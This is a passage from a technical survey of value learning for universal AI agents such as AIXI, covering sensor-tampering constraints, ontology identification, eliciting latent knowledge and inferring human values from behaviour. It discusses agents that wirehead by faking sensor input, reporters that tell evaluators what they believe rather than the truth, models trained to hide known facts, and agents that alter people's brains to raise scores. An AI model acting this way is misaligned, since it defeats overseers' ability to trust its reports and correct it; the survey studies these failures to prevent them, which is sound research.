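The proof replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s) and sums over r. The average of C(u | s, r) over the rewards that C predicts is C(u), so reward drops out of the formula. Losing is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The restriction applies Armstrong's condition to actions, since a permitted action cannot change the expected probability of any utility function. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensors inside the agent's model.

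The argument assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensors work, that at least one action satisfies the constraint, and that the sensors fail only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. If the sensors could fail in other ways, the agent could learn from false rewards. The theorem covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions to later work. The constraint removes only the incentive to tamper. In the neutral position, both utility functions give 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint even though the agent can no longer learn from the sensor.

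Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, 7 possible rewards and 10 utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the reward signal was stuck at its maximum. The constrained agent worked out C from B, using two states where the sensors were known to work. Under most settings, the constraint allowed it to choose only states with working sensors.

Everitt and Hutter list as an open question whether a universal learner's priors over environments and over utility functions could be made consistent. Exact agreement looks unlikely. Suppose every candidate utility function gives a healthy crop a score of 1, but the agent expects the grower to mistype one score in a thousand. C then assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while B assigns it 0.999, so the constraint forbids the agent from growing a healthy crop. A universal mixture gives some weight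 to many accidents of this kind, so the constraint might exclude every action. A constraint that tolerated small differences would avoid this, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

### AIXI with a general utility function

Dewey and others proposed AIXI-like agents with utility functions but did not work out in general when such agents are well defined. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of any continuous utility function on histories. A utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future make almost no difference to its value. Dewey's value learner in effect maximises one fixed function on histories, so the definition includes it whenever that function is continuous.

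Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose the first press of a button yields 1 − 1/t if it happens in cycle t, and later presses yield nothing. The agent should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more cycle, so it has no best policy.

Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so a designer who uses a general utility function also has to decide what a history is worth if it stops. AIXI's reward formula fixes this value implicitly.

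Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure's missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that AIXI treats the end of its observations exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action can earn it some reward. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best available outcome and the agent seeks it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this shift wouldn't change the agent's choices.

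Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They suggest that a program that stops has merely failed to predict what comes next. In that case, the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, using the Choquet integral, a tool from imprecise probability theory.

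Their "perilous" environment has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the history has a 1/2 chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t).

| How the agent treats a history that stops | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |

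Under the death reading, an agent that always picks action 2 has a probability of 2^(−t) of receiving the reward in cycle t, and the weighted sum is 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value is higher under the ignorance reading because this environment has no reward of 0. Even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, so the total is 4/3. The agent therefore prefers action 1 under the death reading and action 2 under the ignorance reading.

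If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two readings give the same values, and AIXI's usual formula fits both. The values differ again when rewards run from −1 to 0. An agent that assumes the worst treats a stopped history as a reward of −1 forever, so it lacks the other agent's reason to seek death, which is that death gives 0, the highest reward.

The ignorance reading also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter show that, under the worst-case rule, a program can approximate from below the value of the best policy if the utility function is continuous and never negative and can itself be approximated this way. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when some rewards are negative. The improvement is modest, because Leike and Hutter had already shown that a near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, and the new result doesn't make that version any easier to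 compute.

Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. Wyeth describes the paper as early work without complete proofs in his note about it, *AIXI with general utility functions*. He doesn't expect it to be easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and the paper doesn't attempt it. For the greenhouse, such a function would have to determine from a long record of actions and camera images whether the plants were alive and the grower was content.

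## How can values refer to things inside a learned program?

A utility function that scores the grower's plants has to identify them in the agent's environment model. But the programs in a universal mixture gain weight by being short and predicting well, and a program can do both without having a separate part that stands for a plant, a diamond or a person.

### Same predictions, different parts

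Suppose a camera is the agent's only sensor, and two programs predict its images equally well after any sequence of actions. One simulates the plants cell by cell. The other tracks patches of colour and has rules for how they grow, droop and turn brown. As with the utility functions Crop and Sweetness, no observation can change the two programs' relative weights, so if the colour-patch program is shorter, it remains more probable. A utility function that looks for living cells would then find them only in the less probable program.

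Wyeth argued in 2026 that we couldn't reliably read AIXI's beliefs even with full access to them, citing Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever output an image of a ripe tomato. Given any program p, we can write a second program that runs p without showing its output, then outputs the image once p stops. An algorithm that could decide whether the second program ever outputs the image would therefore also decide whether p stops, and no algorithm can do that for every p.

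Whether a program simulates plants is not a property of this kind, because the two greenhouse programs have the same outputs but simulate different things. Some questions about a program's inner workings are also undecidable, such as whether it will ever reach a certain line of code. But these results concern a single method that must be right about every program. Someone can still analyse one particular program, or run it for a million steps to see what it does. Rice's theorem is a good reason not to expect a general method for interpreting every program in AIXI's mixture, but it doesn't show that the plants in one useful model are impossible to find. A more basic obstacle is that nobody has defined what would count as finding them.

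### When the model of physics changes

A utility function can also stop referring to its intended object when the agent's model improves. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They think of physics in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that picks out the atoms in the system's initial model. Later, the system adopts a nuclear model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in this model, so every outcome scores 0.

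The system would still act, but its choices would depend entirely on a model it considers almost certainly false. Suppose it gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999999 and the atomic model the remaining 0.000001. One plan would make a million diamonds if the nuclear model is true and 10 if the atomic model is true. Another would make none in the first case and 11 in the second. Both plans score 0 under the nuclear model, so the system chooses the second plan because it makes one more diamond under the atomic model.

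An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing, and Soares calls the task of finding the intended things in a new model ontology identification. For example, the system may have to recognize that a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, is a carbon atom. He suggests that the system could keep the sense data behind the original labels. When a better model explained those data, the system would attach the labels to whatever caused them according to that model. He thinks this approach is promising but needs new ideas, particularly about models with several levels of description, since people seldom think about their surroundings atom by atom.

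Another difficulty is that sense data have many causes. A diamond, the light it reflects and the pattern on the camera's sensor all help explain a picture of a diamond, and the label doesn't specify which of them the programmers meant.

### Translating a utility function between two models

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed a translation method for models with finitely many hidden states. Such a model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state.

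In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, so its utility function no longer fits its model.

The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability distribution over the old states s′. The new utility function is the average

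U_new(s) = Σ_{s′} φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′).

De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other. This requires a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. To predict the result of a move to the right in the five-place corridor, we translate the agent's position with φ, make the move in the four-place model, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should match the five-place model's prediction. The reverse procedure should work too, and the translated states should produce the right observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the expected extra log loss, and a program adjusts both maps to reduce the total.

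The best of ten runs gave the following map. The last column applies it to a different goal, standing at old place 3.

| New place | Matching old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the original goal is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle place gets about half credit because it resembles old places 2 and 3 equally. Whether it deserves half credit depends on why someone wanted the agent at old place 3. If the reason was to be one step from the right end, only new place 4 should count, but the map doesn't include reasons.

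De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and time steps. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so if the agent discovers something entirely new, such as a side room off the corridor, the method has to count it as some place in the old corridor. The method also can't separate states that neither the sensors nor the actions distinguish, such as a real plant and a perfect imitation.

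De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes a utility function for one understandable model, and a procedure that translates it to every other model before the agent starts running. For a universal learner, the procedure would have to translate the function to infinitely many programs, including some that contain nothing like the original model's states.

### Utility functions over hidden states

In 2012 Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the hidden states of that model. If ν is the most probable model given the history h, and z is a possible sequence of its hidden states, the utility of the history is

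U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, ν) × u(z).

Hibbard used two small examples to argue that such an agent would not delude itself. To see why, suppose the agent tends a greenhouse where the plants need water on half of all mornings, and a camera shows whether they do. The function u gives 1 for each day the plants get the right treatment and 0 for each other day. With a clear view, the agent can score 1 every day. If it puts a photograph of healthy plants in front of the lens, its model still implies that the real plants need water half the time, but it can no longer see when. It can then only guess, and expects to score 0.5 a day, so it has a reason to keep the lens clear.

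This works only if the model includes the effect of the photograph, which a universal learner could probably discover. The function u is harder to supply. Its designer must write it before the agent has learned a model, so Hibbard says it must start as a specification that the agent matches to structures in the model. Such a specification makes assumptions about the environment, and Hibbard accepts that the approach cannot work in every environment. He expects it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world. He later proposed questioning models of people about what they value. In a greenhouse, a specification such as "a green thing that grows from soil and bears red fruit" might work for years but fail once the agent learned to make something else that fitted it.

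### Mennen's variant of AIXI

Hibbard's formula uses one model at a time. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen defines utility for every program in the mixture. AIXI's probability for a series of observations is a sum of weights over the programs that output them. Rewards depend only on the observations, so we can move them inside that sum. Mennen then replaces them with a utility function U(q, a_1…a_m) that depends on the program q and the agent's actions:

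a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × U(q, a_1…a_m).

The innermost sum covers the programs that output the observations e_1 to e_m when the agent takes the actions a_1 to a_m. Each program q is deterministic, so q and the actions determine everything that happens in the simulated world, including events that no camera records. If U counts the living plants in that world, the agent can't raise U by showing itself a photograph of plants.

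Mennen concludes that there is no danger of wireheading, since U only has to compute everything that happens and rate how desirable it is. The conclusion holds if U can do that, but the formula doesn't specify how U would identify a plant in an arbitrary program.

Suppose that, of the two greenhouse programs, the colour-patch program has 80% of the weight and the cell-by-cell program has 20%. If U finds no plants in the colour-patch program and always gives it 0, the agent's choices depend only on the cell-by-cell program. This may be harmless here because both programs make the same predictions. But if U counts green patches as plants, a photograph of healthy plants scores as well as the plants themselves in the program with most of the weight, so the agent could have a reason to use the photograph.

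### One shared program for many pieces of experience

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the difficulty to AIXI's habit of explaining the whole history with a single program. Such a program has no obvious states to which anyone could attach a value. They propose cutting the history into pieces, such as separate images, and looking for a shared program S and a description q_i of each piece, so that S produces piece i when given q_i. The best choice minimises the total length

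ℓ(S) + Σ_i ℓ(q_i).

Suppose the rules for drawing any image of a greenhouse take 8,000 bits, and each of 1,000 images needs another 500 bits to specify its details. Compressing the images separately repeats the rules every time and takes 8.5 million bits, while compressing them with a shared program takes 508,000 bits. The 500-bit descriptions can then serve as states, because they all use the same code. If one part of the code specifies the height of a plant, it does so in every image.

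In this scheme, rewards are only a way to teach values. During an early period, people reward the agent for what they want, and it learns how good each state is. It then stores those values and uses them to choose its actions, instead of pursuing the rewards directly. The agent can later look for patterns in the descriptions and build a more abstract representation on top of them. It leaves the lower level unchanged because changing S would break the link between the states and their values.

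Hibbard suggested that an agent should safely learn a model of its environment and of people's values before it starts to pursue those values. Potapov and Rodionov object that this learning never ends, because new people are born. They would let the agent's values and abilities develop together, and they think an immature agent's model is too poor for it to make dangerous plans. They admit they cannot prove the approach safe.

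A shared program gives values something stable to refer to. But the agent chooses the program for how well it compresses data, so the program's descriptions might record brightness and camera angle and contain nothing that corresponds to a healthy plant. The agent could also learn from rewards to value the image of a healthy plant rather than the plant itself, since both were present when the reward came.

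### The social-reward experiment

Potapov and Rodionov tested only the idea of storing values, in a much simpler setting. Their learner used SARSA rather than universal induction. SARSA is a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, and the researchers supplied the states.

The environment had a starting state and ten levels of five states each. The learner moved from level to level and then returned to the start. Every move gave a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, standing for bodily pleasure. One state on the last level was dangerous, and a "social" reward of −100 taught the learner to avoid it. After this training, the researchers changed all the somatic rewards at random and compared three learners. One still received the social reward. The other two received only the new somatic rewards, but one of them added its own stored values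 to those rewards.

In the first environment, each action always had the same result. In the second, actions had random results, and the third was a more regular version of the second.

| Environment | Measure | Social reward continues | Social reward stops | Social reward stops, stored values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bad states | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| First | Average reward | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
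| Second | Bad states | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Second | Average reward | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| Third | Bad states | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |
| Third | Average reward | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |

The average reward is per action and includes the social penalty, even for learners that no longer received it. This average is hard to reconcile with the percentages. If 30.2% of actions had incurred a penalty of 100, the average would be about −30, and it would still be below −1.7 if 30.2% of the eleven-step circuits had incurred one. So the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the learners.

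On that comparison, stored values worked about as well as a teacher who never stopped giving the social reward. But the dangerous state was the same entry in the same table throughout. The learner never had to recognise the danger in a new model, which is the hard part of ontology identification. (Potapov and Rodionov also tried to infer one agent's values from its effects on another.)

### Eliciting latent knowledge

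*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), later posed a similar problem for neural networks. In its example, a vault protects a diamond. A trained predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and an AI system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must account for the picture, so its calculations probably contain the information that the camera is misleading.

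The problem is to train a "reporter" that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide training answers only for cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would get all those cases right.

A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond's coordinates and report whether they are inside the vault or in a thief's bag. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. If the thief leaves a convincing picture, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator outputs that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

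Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator over the simulator. One was to penalise long reporters, because the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, and the model of human reasoning does not. Once the translator is longer than the simulator, the penalty favours the simulator.

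Another idea was to penalise reporters that depend on the final video, since the predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it can predict the images. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond in place, and then may or may not steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone, so a reporter that answers as early as possible may still report what people will believe.

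ARC rejects a strategy if it can describe one plausible case where the strategy fails, so these examples don't show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. In 2021 the researchers were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Matching the model's concepts to human ones would not be enough. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent and its developers already use the same variables. They define an honest answer as the one most probable under the agent's own model. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that treats all agents that perform optimally in training as equally good may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly.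 For example, an agent trained on an engineer's correct labels for computer code might later approve code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for methods that evaluate only behaviour. It doesn't show that the dishonest agent is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that use agents' internal workings to choose between agents that behave alike.

Some evidence suggests that such methods can find useful information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a language model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the opening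 words of a reply and let the model complete it, which didn't involve the model's internals. But the researchers had chosen secrets that people could easily state and check, so the test didn't involve unfamiliar concepts.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method meant to change how a model generalises. The method trains the model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available to check those answers, so success depends on the model extending the pattern correctly.

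ARC has turned to explaining networks from their parameters. Its *Competing with sampling* sets a more concrete goal for 2025, which is to learn more about a network's outputs than running it on random inputs would show. In 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* achieved this for one kind of wide network before training. Such networks have not yet learned anything about diamonds or people, so the result is an early step towards interpreting a trained model.

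Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation between two models must exist. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Someone who knows either variable learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

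The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one, and their details are otherwise independent. To see why Alice's variable must pass this test, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his hidden variable. X₁ accounts for the link between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of this result for variables that pass the test approximately.

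The variety of a tomato plant might come close to passing the test if X₁ and X₂ describe fruit from different branches. A program could then determine the variety without having a separate part for it, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to extract it from the program. A theft that leaves no trace in the images fails the test, so two models can predict the same video but differ on whether the diamond is still there.

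## Can human values be inferred from a model of human behaviour?

A universal learner that spent long enough in a greenhouse would predict the grower's everyday behaviour very accurately. The grower's values help produce that behaviour, so a good model of the behaviour presumably contains some information about the values. Three proposals try to extract that information. In the first, the machine asks simulated people what they think of possible futures. In the second, it looks for other agents in its surroundings and adopts their values. In the third, it works out which goal a person's behaviour serves best. All three are difficult because people make mistakes, so what someone does is an imperfect guide to what they want.

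### Asking simulated people

Hibbard starts from the problem that a machine needs great learning ability to learn human values, but a machine with that ability is safe only if it already knows them. His solution uses two agents. The first learns but never acts. It needs a record of how people respond to actions, so many simpler agents hold conversations, each with just one person. Hibbard reasons that none of these simpler agents would learn enough about society to threaten it.

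After a period that the designers choose, the learner outputs the most probable program for everything it has observed. A second agent uses this program to plan. To evaluate a possible future, it simulates conversations with the people in the program and asks each of them to score that future from 0 to 1. It communicates with them through the same words and images that the helpers used, so nobody has to find a person's values in the program's code.

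In Hibbard's first version, the modelled people score their own recent experience at the end of the possible future, which gives the agent a reason to change them. Suppose one plan would run the greenhouse well, and everyone would score the result 0.7. Another plan would alter people's brains so that they scored any experience 1. The agent would choose the second plan. Hibbard therefore has present-day people score the future instead. The agent connects two copies of the program, one set in the present and one in the future, and the present-day person explores the future through simulated images and sounds. Someone who sees the altered people might score that future 0.1, so altering people no longer helps the agent.

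Hibbard also thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving outdated values, so the agent relearns the model and the scores at regular intervals. These updates are a fixed part of its design, not actions it chooses for their expected utility.

The agent's utility is the average of everyone's scores. The fixed range gives each person the same maximum influence, and averaging over many people evens out individual inconsistencies. But an average can neglect a minority. Suppose three people score one plan 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score another 0.6. The averages are 0.63 and 0.6, so the agent picks the first plan. An agent that maximised the lowest score, as the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice suggests, would pick the second. But if nothing could satisfy one person, that agent would rate every plan equally bad. As a compromise, Hibbard transforms each score before averaging,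 so that improving a low score counts for more than improving a high one. For example, if each score u becomes (3u − u²)/2, the plans get 0.68 and 0.72, and the agent picks the second. A person who has died counts as 0, because leaving the dead out of the average would reward the agent for the deaths of unhappy people.

Hibbard's learner uses its single best program instead of a universal mixture because a machine can find that program in finite time. Hibbard allows only programs with finitely many states, which always produce a next observation. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits lists everything the learner has seen. It gives the data a probability of 1, so its prior weight times that probability is 2^(−10,000). Any longer program has a smaller prior weight, and no probability exceeds 1, so its product must be lower. The learner therefore needs to check only programs of up to 10,000 bits.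 That search is finite, though too long to carry out in practice, whereas a mixture over all programs is an infinite sum that a machine can only approximate.

The drawback is that the agent ignores every other explanation. If the most probable program has 60% of the posterior weight and its grower would welcome automatic watering, the agent plans as though the real grower certainly would too, even if the grower in every other program would hate it. Hibbard also shows that the most probable program may not be the true one, no matter how long the history is.

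The proposal also requires the simulated people to answer questions that nobody has ever put to the real ones, about futures unlike anything in the record, and the theorems on prediction error don't guarantee that such answers are right. Each answer depends on what the simulated person can see and hear of the future, so a well-hidden theft would still get a high score, as with the human simulator in the vault example. Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but he expects them on the whole to give catastrophes low scores. That expectation seems reasonable for catastrophes that are easy to see.

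### Detecting another agent

AIXI can learn a program that contains people, but nothing in its design lets it adopt their values. Potapov and Rodionov propose a prior that describes the world as an environment plus any number of agents, each with its own program and history. With no agents, such a description is an ordinary AIXI model, so the learner loses no hypotheses. If other agents exist, describing them as agents should shorten the whole description, and the learner then has a representation of their values that it can adopt. Potapov and Rodionov call this idea "universal empathy".

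They first tested whether a second agent could be detected in this way. Two agents acted at the same time in a small simulated environment, and both learned by SARSA, the table-based method from their social-reward experiment. The first agent's record contained its own actions, rewards and states, but not the other agent's actions. The researchers then compared the lengths of two descriptions of this record.

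The one-agent description needs a table of the probabilities of moving between states, plus enough bits to specify what happened. The second agent's choices look like chance in this description, even if the environment is deterministic. The two-agent description needs a larger table, the second agent's rewards, its learning rule and a record of its random actions, but it predicts each step better.

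Suppose the one-agent model takes 1,000 bits and then 1 bit per cycle, and the two-agent model takes 3,000 bits and then half a bit per cycle. The lengths are equal after 4,000 cycles. After 10,000 cycles they are 11,000 and 8,000 bits, so the two-agent model is 2^3,000 times more probable under the universal prior. In the experiments, the two-agent description was likewise longer at first and much shorter after enough cycles, in both deterministic and random environments. Potapov and Rodionov note that the initial gap would never close if there were no second agent.

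The test was favourable because the researchers wrote the two-agent model themselves, with the correct learning rule, instead of making the learner search for it. They also did not compare it with two-agent models that attributed the wrong values to the second agent. The result therefore suggests that a learner could discover that a second agent is present, which is easier than discovering what that agent wants.

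In a second experiment, the first agent tried to estimate the second agent's values. It repeated one action in a given state for a while and counted how often it returned to that state, then did the same with other actions. If one action led to more returns than another, the first agent took this as a sign that the second agent liked that action, and added the estimate to its own reward.

The second agent earned least when the first pursued only its own reward. It did much better when the first agent received the second's reward directly, and almost as well when the first agent had to estimate that reward. The first agent's own reward fell in both cases, which Potapov and Rodionov consider acceptable because its main aim was to help.

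Counting visits works for inferring the second agent's values if that agent usually gets what it wants. A grower who keeps forgetting the key and returning to the shed would appear to value being in the shed.

### Measuring how well a policy serves a goal

Vanessa Kosoy's approach uses competence as evidence of a goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) seeks a theory that could determine which systems are agents and what they pursue. It isn't enough to find a utility function that a system's policy maximises, because every policy maximises the function that gives 1 for following exactly that policy and 0 for anything else.

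Kosoy's measure therefore weighs the policy's success against the length of the utility function. For a policy π and a utility function U, let

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π on U).

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as policy π under utility function U, then g(π | U) is 10 bits. The score for the pair is g(π | U) − K(U), where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. When the machine infers a goal from behaviour, each extra bit of score doubles the probability of U.

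The result depends on how we draw the random policies. Suppose the shortest program for the grower's behaviour is 1,000 bits long and the record contains 5,000 yes-or-no choices. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Utility function | K(U) | g with random programs | Score | g with random choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living plants | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
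| Doing exactly what the grower does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Dead plants | 205 | 0 | −205 | 0 | −205 |

If we toss a coin for each choice, we almost never reproduce the grower's behaviour, so the copying function ranks first. If we instead toss a coin for each bit of a program, short policies are more probable, and the copying function gains nothing from its length. The dead-plants function ranks low with both methods, because almost any policy kills plants at least as well as the grower does.

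This measure has the advantage of not assuming a particular goal. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that a test of accuracy would rate a system as unintelligent if it answered questions wrongly on purpose. Kosoy's measure could give the same system a high score for the goal of answering wrongly.

In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a reader raised the serious objection that general planning algorithms are short. Suppose 500 bits are enough for a program that takes any utility function and searches for a good policy, given enough time. A random program has a chance of at least 2^(−(K(U) + 500)) of doing as well as any policy that this search can match. So g is at most K(U) + 500, and no such policy can score more than 500, however capable it is. Kosoy replied that the version based on program length alone is a toy model, and that a realistic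 one would also count computing time. A short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run would then no longer make the grower's skill look ordinary.

Counting computing time does not account for systematic mistakes. Suppose the grower wants living plants but wrongly believes that they need heavy watering every August. The goal "living plants, and wet soil in August" might take 30 more bits to write than the real one, but if it makes the grower's policy 50 bits harder to match, its score is 20 bits higher. The machine would assign it about a million times the probability of the real goal, and would water heavily every August.

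A bias towards short utility functions can cause a similar error. In ordinary life, the same actions may produce both a certain brain chemistry and the kind of happiness people would endorse after long reflection. If the chemistry is easier to specify, the machine will infer that the chemistry is what people value, although the two goals could require very different actions once the machine can alter brains.

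### Finding the right person

Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), now called Physicalist Superimitation, is a complete proposal built around this measure. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which lets the machine look for agents among the programs that the universe runs.

The machine first looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by following a different policy. The person who switched the machine on is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps a distant civilisation that could have invaded long ago.

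The next step is to decide which precursor is the user. The user should have a close causal connection to the machine, like someone at its keyboard, and should pursue goals about as competently as a human does. The second condition is partly meant to exclude a powerful being that simulates the machine's whole world. A short program might describe such a being, and the machine might conclude that the being was its creator and therefore its user. The being would presumably be far more competent than a human, so the machine could exclude it.

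Finally, the machine infers the user's utility function and acts to maximise it. It considers the user only as they were before it started running, so it can't change the function by manipulating them later. It also has no reward channel to seize. If several people qualify as users, the machine combines their utility functions.

Much of this is unfinished. The definition of a precursor may have gaps, and telling humans apart from other agents would require knowledge from outside computer science. The measure of competence also has to produce sensible results for real people, whose errors may look like goals.

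### The same behaviour from different aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this difficulty in a general form. They explain a person's policy π with two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that connects wishes to behaviour, such as skill, false beliefs and bad habits. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if

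p(R) = π.

They assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, including ones that never occur. Better prediction therefore can't help it infer the person's values, so their result is directly relevant to universal learners.

Without further assumptions, any reward function is possible, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards then implies that no policy the machine could follow is safe, because each one, under some reward function, falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible amount.

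In prediction, a preference for short programs is one way to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it could also work here. They give three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour but give no useful information about what the person wants. The table lists them with the intended explanation of the grower's behaviour and its opposite.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Length in bits |
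|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Does what the grower does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 1,015 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the grower does, otherwise 0 | 1,025 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the grower does, otherwise 0 | 1,030 |
| Intended | Pursues rewards with the grower's skills, habits and false beliefs | Living plants | 1,200 |
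| Reversed | Treats every reward as a penalty, then plans as the grower does | Dead plants | 1,205 |

The lengths are invented, but the relations between them follow the proof. As before, the shortest program for the grower's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Suppose the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" takes 10 bits. Adding it to any compatible pair gives a program for the grower's behaviour, which must be at least 1,000 bits long, so the pair must be at least 990 bits long.

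We can also build each degenerate pair from the program for the behaviour. For the indifferent pair, we add an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward function that is always 0, which together might take 15 bits. For the other two, we add a simple search for the highest or lowest number and a check on whether an action matches the grower's. In this example, all three pairs are within 40 bits of the minimum. More generally, each degenerate pair is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a constant, which depends on the programming language but not on how complicated the person is.

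The reversed pair is always close in length to the intended one, because it adds only two sign changes. It could even be shorter in a language where minimising is easier to express than maximising. Simplicity is therefore not a reliable reason to think that the grower wants living plants rather than dead ones.

Under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, the lengths in the table make the indifferent pair 2^185 times as probable as the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-bit code. Their result applies to languages in which the basic operations, such as applying a planner or changing a sign, have short programs.

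### Is the intended explanation longer?

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as possible, but not that the intended pair is longer. Small differences in length greatly affect probability under this prior. If the intended pair took only 990 bits, it would be 2^25 (about 34 million) times as probable as the indifferent pair. The argument against simplicity therefore also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is not close to the minimum length.

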